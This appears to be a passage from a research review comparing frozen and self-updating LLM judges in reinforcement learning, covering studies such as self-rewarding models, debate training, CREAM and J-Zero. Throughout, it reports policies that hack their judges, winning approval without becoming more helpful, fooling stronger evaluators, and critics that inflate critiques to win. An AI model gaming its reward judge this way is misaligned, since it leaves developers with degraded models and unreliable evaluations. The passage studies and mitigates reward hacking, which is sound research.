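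Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen 3 judges to imitate OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on general requests, then used them to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every policy trained with a direct judge, which doesn't reason before scoring, ended up hacking it. Larger direct judges delayed the hacking and raised peak performance, but neither a 14-billion-parameter judge nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b. Before policy training, that judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter direct judge had (0.86 against 0.88).

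The researchers then read the policy's answers and found that it had learned to win approval from the small judge it was trained against without becoming more helpful or doing what the user asked. The same kind of answer fooled two much stronger judges, the reference judge and GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark. On that benchmark, this 8-billion-parameter model outscored Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. Adding warnings to the reference judge's instructions didn't help.

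The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. When the team skipped that stage and trained the judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies hacked them much as they had hacked the direct judges. A judge that imitates the reference's reasoning probably also acquires some of its weaknesses, so whatever fools one will often fool the other. In both studies the final measure is a single language model, which can't detect hacking that works on it.

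Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that risk by checking their judges against three frontier models from different companies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, and a judge marked each answer against a list of criteria. The two judges were GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria before training, and gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 92%.

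At regular checkpoints, the team counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint but that all three frontier models rejected.

| Judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, had a false-positive rate of 10.3% on medical criteria, about twice the 4.8% rate of the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Over the training runs, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

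Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for a poor list of criteria. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy when they marked answers against the list, but preferred the untrained one when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. A larger judge applies criteria more faithfully, but the policy will still learn to exploit whatever they leave out.

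### When the judge is weaker than the policy

If training works, the policy becomes more capable than its frozen self-judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this account, how quickly hacking worsens depends on the gap in ability between policy and judge. Alternatively, it could depend only on the judge's ability.

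Their main experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, then began to hack the judge, and the policy's reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the policy began hacking sooner. But weakening the judge also widens the gap between it and the policy, so both explanations predict this result.

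Wang chose combinations of judge and policy to test whether the gap between the two sets the pace of hacking. A 3-billion-parameter judge has a larger lead over a 0.5-billion policy than a 7-billion judge has over a 1.5-billion policy, both in parameter ratio and in measured skill. If the gap set the pace, hacking should take at least as long in the first combination. Instead, hacking reached the halfway point on the depth measure described earlier in about 26 steps in the first combination, compared with 90 in the second. A second pair of combinations gave the same ordering.

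Wang's judges were nearly all at least as strong as their policies, so these results don't contradict Kenton and colleagues on weaker judges. The exception was the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, which is smaller than the 1.5-billion policy but solved almost as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). Hacking began after 18 steps with this judge and after 17 with the 1.5-billion judge. The small judge came from a newer family, and both judges ended up accepting nearly everything, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

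Mahmoud and colleagues kept GPT-4o mini as the medical judge and trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrong credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for all three, which is some evidence that a wider gap between policy and judge doesn't make hacking much worse. For judges like these, improving the judge seems to matter more than keeping the policy small. None of these studies tested a policy far stronger than its judge, which is the case that would matter most for a frozen judge in a long training run.

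Kenton and colleagues tried to make a weak judge harder to hack using debate. The policy writes a solution and then, in a second role, writes a critique arguing that the solution is wrong. The frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both roles train the same model, so the critic can improve along with the solver.

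| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas with the judge alone it declined. This may be the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. For the weakened judge, adding a third turn in which the solver replied to the critique made up for much of the lost ability.

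The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Debate took longer to reach its peak because only half of each training batch went to writing solutions and the team had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. The experiment covered only maths with checkable answers, so it is unknown whether debate works for advice or essays.

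The same researchers also tested whether comparing answers would make the judge harder to hack. They showed it two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose the mistake in a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than the one that scored solutions individually, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

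## Should the judge stay frozen while the model improves?

A frozen judge applies the same standard from the first training step to the last, but a policy that keeps improving may eventually write answers the judge can't tell apart. The alternative is to update the judge along with the policy, which is easy with a self-judge because each new version of the policy can take over the judging. Training that improves the model's answers may also improve its judging. But if the judge rewards a mistake, the next policy will make that mistake more often, and the next judge may be more willing to accept it.

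### Two ways a judge can go out of date

A developer can refresh a stale reward model by having the same frozen judge label new answers and then retraining the reward model on those labels.

A frozen judge that scores answers live doesn't get better from seeing new ones. It goes out of date when the policy's remaining mistakes become too subtle for it to detect, and the developer then has to improve or replace it.

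### Self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a judge that would improve during training. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contained an answer, a written assessment and a score out of 5. The team kept only assessments whose scores ranked the answers the way people had.

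In each round, a separate fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each. The current model scores every answer three times, using criteria such as relevance and clarity, and averages the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair unless they tie. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

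GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The experiment ended there, with no sign of a plateau. The answers more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4. However, a small blind comparison by the researchers also favoured the later models. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

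The judge improved much less than the policy. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The judging examples, which relied on human rankings, had already raised that agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the first round.

These results don't show that updating the judge helped. The starting model judges the first round either way, so updating can only make a difference from the second round on. Yuan and colleagues ran one round with an updated judge and didn't run a comparison with a frozen one.

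### Later versions of the method

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The model answers prompts, judges the answers, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgements and picks the better ones. DPO then trains it on pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), explains that if the judge stops improving, the quality of its feedback levels off and the policy starts to exploit it. Meta-rewarding outperformed self-rewarding on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge came to agree more with people and with GPT-4. But the meta-judge is the same model as the judge, so it probably can't correct judgements based on something false that the model has learned.

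*CREAM* (2024) checks the current model's ranking of the answers against the previous round's model. When they differ, training gives some weight to the reversed label, which works much like a soft label. On five benchmarks of maths, science and common sense, a Llama 3 model started at an average of 80.2%. Plain self-rewarding took it to 81.0% after one round and 80.7% after two, whereas *CREAM* took it to 81.7% and then 83.4%.

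Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a problem with the answers themselves. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too, and the two answers in a pair become more alike. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between them shrank to about a ninth of its original size, according to GPT-4o mini. DPO moves the policy's weights in the direction

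$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)$$

and for two nearly identical answers the terms almost cancel, leaving the policy with little to learn. Freezing the judge wouldn't solve this, because it happens even when every label is right.

Their solution takes answers from different points in training. The starting model supplies most of the rejected answers. The team also trains a temporary "future" model one step ahead of the current one and uses its best answer if it scores higher than the current model's best. The current model still does all the judging. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The first row comes from a different study with a different evaluator, so only the last three are directly comparable.

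| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| With past answers | 6.0% | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| With past and future answers | 6.0% | 19.1% | 29.4% | – | – |

A round with a future model includes two training runs, so two of those rounds take about as much computation as four ordinary ones. Most of the eventual gain comes from the old rejected answers. Plain self-rewarding was still improving on AlpacaEval after four rounds, but it had peaked after three on the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench benchmarks.

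Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a frozen outside model. The policies did about as well with the 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ as with the 8-billion-parameter self-judge. They did clearly better with the 13-billion version, whether or not the training used past and future answers. Updating the self-judge every round therefore didn't make up for starting with a weaker judge. But AutoJ's developers built it for judging, so its advantage may not come from size alone.

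### The same self-judge, frozen and updated

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen self-judge with an updated one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for three rounds to answer safely. In one set of runs the current model judged the answers, and in the other a copy of the starting model did. The current model wrote new answers every round in both sets, so the frozen judge wasn't labelling outdated ones. GPT-5 decided which answers were actually safe.

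The share of safe answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% with the updated judge and to about 91.5% with the frozen one. The researchers didn't test whether this 0.7-point difference was statistically significant, and it could easily be noise.

Fidelity, the share of the policy's answers on which the judge's verdict matched GPT-5's, rose from 84.8% to 91.1% with the updated judge and stayed at 84.8% with the frozen one. The increase doesn't settle whether updating improved the judge, because fidelity depends on how many answers are safe as well as on the judge's skill. By the end, a judge that called every answer safe would have scored 92.2%. The updated judge may have become better at recognising unsafe answers, or it may simply have approved more answers, safe and unsafe alike.

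Updating the judge did much more harm when the first labels were poor. The team reversed some of the correct labels, but only in the first round. Both versions of the policy went through the same first round, so any difference afterwards came from the judge. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, from the end of round one to the end of round three.

| First-round labels matching GPT-5 | Updated self-judge | Frozen self-judge |
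|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | About 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | About 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

In the 72.1% case, the policy lost only about half a point in the first round. A developer checking it then would have seen almost nothing wrong, but the updated judge later lost another 12.8 points. The frozen judge never learned from the bad labels, so they did not affect the quality of its later labels.

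Zhu and colleagues explain the spiral through the weights that the policy and judge share. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the policy's answers, $h$ the gradient of a loss that measures mistakes in judging, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. One step changes the judging loss by roughly

$$-\eta\, g\cdot h$$

If $g$ and $h$ point in broadly the same direction, learning to answer better also makes the model a better judge. If enough labels are wrong, $g\cdot h$ can become negative, in which case a training step makes the model a worse judge. This argument covers only a single step, so it doesn't prove that the damage builds up over several rounds, though it did in these experiments.

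A weak model can collapse even when nobody tampers with its labels. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B started with 88.6% safe answers and a fidelity of 71.8%. After three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, only 45.4% of its answers were safe, and its fidelity had fallen to 44.4%, close to what a judge that accepted everything would score. *CREAM* slowed the decline but ended at 56.4%. The model improved consistently only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong labels at the start.

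The stronger, 8-billion-parameter policy also improved when enough of its wrong labels were corrected, giving 95.6% safe answers instead of 92.2%. That 3.4-point gain is about five times the difference between the frozen and updated judges, so a developer with some money for human labels would probably gain more from improving the first round than from choosing whether to freeze the judge.

Freezing is not a complete protection either, since policies hacked frozen judges in many of the earlier experiments.

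### Updating the judge more slowly

Zhu and colleagues also tried a compromise that lets the judge change, but less than it otherwise would. At the start of each round, they take 16 fixed questions with answers and work out which changes to the weights would affect the judge's verdicts on them. They then remove part of each training update that points in those directions. If $\Delta$ is the planned update and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the model receives

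$$\Delta-\alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary self-rewarding. With $\alpha=1$ the judge's verdicts on the 16 examples stay approximately fixed, but its verdicts on other answers can still change.

At $\alpha=0.5$, Llama 3.1 8B gave 91.9% safe answers, between the results with the frozen and updated judges, and training took only 2.4% longer. The weaker Llama 3.2 3B ended at 84.4%, compared with 45.4% under ordinary self-rewarding, but this was still below its 88.6% before training.

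Raising $\alpha$ to 1 reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's result to about 90.5%, lower than with a separate frozen judge. This is probably because the policy and judge share the same weights, so blocking changes to the judge also blocks some useful changes to the policy. A separate frozen copy avoids this conflict but requires keeping a second model in memory.

Another option is to update the judge but check it against outside labels after every round. Zhu and colleagues found that 128 labelled answers gave an average fidelity estimate of 90.9% for a healthy run and 74.6% for a damaged one, with standard deviations of about 1 and 2 points. These estimates are precise enough to detect a collapse. But if 92% of answers are safe, a random sample of 128 contains only about ten unsafe ones, too few to show whether the judge has become more lenient towards them. A developer should therefore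 add more unsafe answers to the sample.

### J-Zero

A judge that learns only from its own verdicts can end up training on its mistakes. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by building pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the models produced it.

J-Zero has three models: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver scores badly, with a penalty for repeating itself, and the Solver gets a higher reward when it scores well. The Challenger and Solver start as copies of the same Qwen 3 base model. The Judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1, so J-Zero tests whether to freeze a judge but not whether a model should judge itself.

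After the Challenger and Solver have trained, the Judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs, neither labeled directly from the Judge's scores. In the first, the Challenger and Solver answer the same task, and the Solver's answer counts as better because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the second, the Challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's single-attempt answer.

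The researchers checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer was better, leaving out pairs where its choice changed with the order of the answers. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, perhaps because the tasks had become hard for both models. It preferred the combined answer 21.1% of the time in the first round, more than half the time from the fourth round, and 70% to 80% of the time later.

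The Judge trained on equal numbers of each kind, so only about 55% of its first-round training labels matched Claude's verdicts. Such labels would be poor data for training a judge from scratch, but they may have done little damage here because the Judge started out strong and took only eight training steps per round.

Chu and colleagues compared the full method with a version that kept the Judge frozen, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. The first column of results averages scores on maths, general reasoning and instruction following. The second averages scores on three open-ended benchmarks graded by other language models.

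| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Updated judge, first kind of pair only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Updated judge, second kind of pair only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Updated judge, both kinds | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with a frozen judge and with an updated one gave similar results for three rounds, so freezing the judge would have lost very little in a short training run. After that, the model trained with the frozen judge levelled off, while the one trained with the updated judge kept improving through round ten. The frozen judge still delivered about 82% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones.

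Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the frozen judge's limited ability, saying that its scores no longer separated good answers from bad once the Solver had reached that limit. The plateau could also have arisen because the frozen judge had not been trained on the Solver's newer answers. The Judge is a trained reward model, and updating it exposes it to those answers, so the benefit may come from fresh data as much as from greater ability. The Judge did improve on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, from 92.6% to 94.0%, mostly on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

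A frozen judge that has reached its limit may also harm training. The Solver trains with GRPO, which divides score differences by the spread of scores among the sampled answers. If the judge gives several good answers almost identical scores, this magnifies the small differences between them. When those differences are meaningless, the policy keeps training on noise.

Results with a smaller judge make the size of the benefit from updating less certain. Updating a 3-billion-parameter Skywork judge added only 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones, compared with 1.7 and 4.4 for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The frozen 3-billion judge also produced a better policy on open-ended tasks than the frozen 8-billion one, 19.6 against 16.4. Such a large difference in the unexpected direction suggests that results may vary considerably between runs. The researchers also chose when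 to stop each run based on the benchmark averages, which somewhat inflates all the final scores.

The method helped a different policy, Llama 3.2 3B, much less. That policy gained 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones, with the 8-billion-parameter judge updating throughout.

### When one model plays every role

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up, in which a single Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters writes the questions, answers them and judges the results. All three roles update the same weights. The judge is rewarded only for giving its score in the right format, so training doesn't directly reward accuracy. The model still improved by an average of 4.54% across several benchmarks. This shows that an updated self-judge can be useful without being trained to judge accurately, but not that updating the judge was better than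 freezing it.

At least one large developer now trains the policy and judge together. DeepSeek (2026) reports that when it trained DeepSeek-V4, a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, the policy also served as the reward model on tasks that are hard to check. The policy judged answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trained both its judging and its answering. This replaced the separate reward model that DeepSeek would otherwise have trained on many human labels.

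DeepSeek trains its judge partly on a small, varied set of human annotations. For tasks that are easy to check, it uses rules and test cases instead of the judge. It describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the approach performs better, but its account includes no comparison with a frozen judge. DeepSeek may also have chosen this approach because few stronger judges were available.

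*AudioRSI* combines the two kinds of reward on the same answer. Its total reward is

$$R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

where the first term depends on whether the answer is correct. The second is the answer's share of wins in the self-judge's comparisons, with a tie counting as half. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any $\alpha$ below 1 guarantees that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, however much the self-judge prefers the wrong one's reasoning. The guarantee is no help on problems where every answer in the group is wrong, because there the self-judge alone decides which of them to reward.
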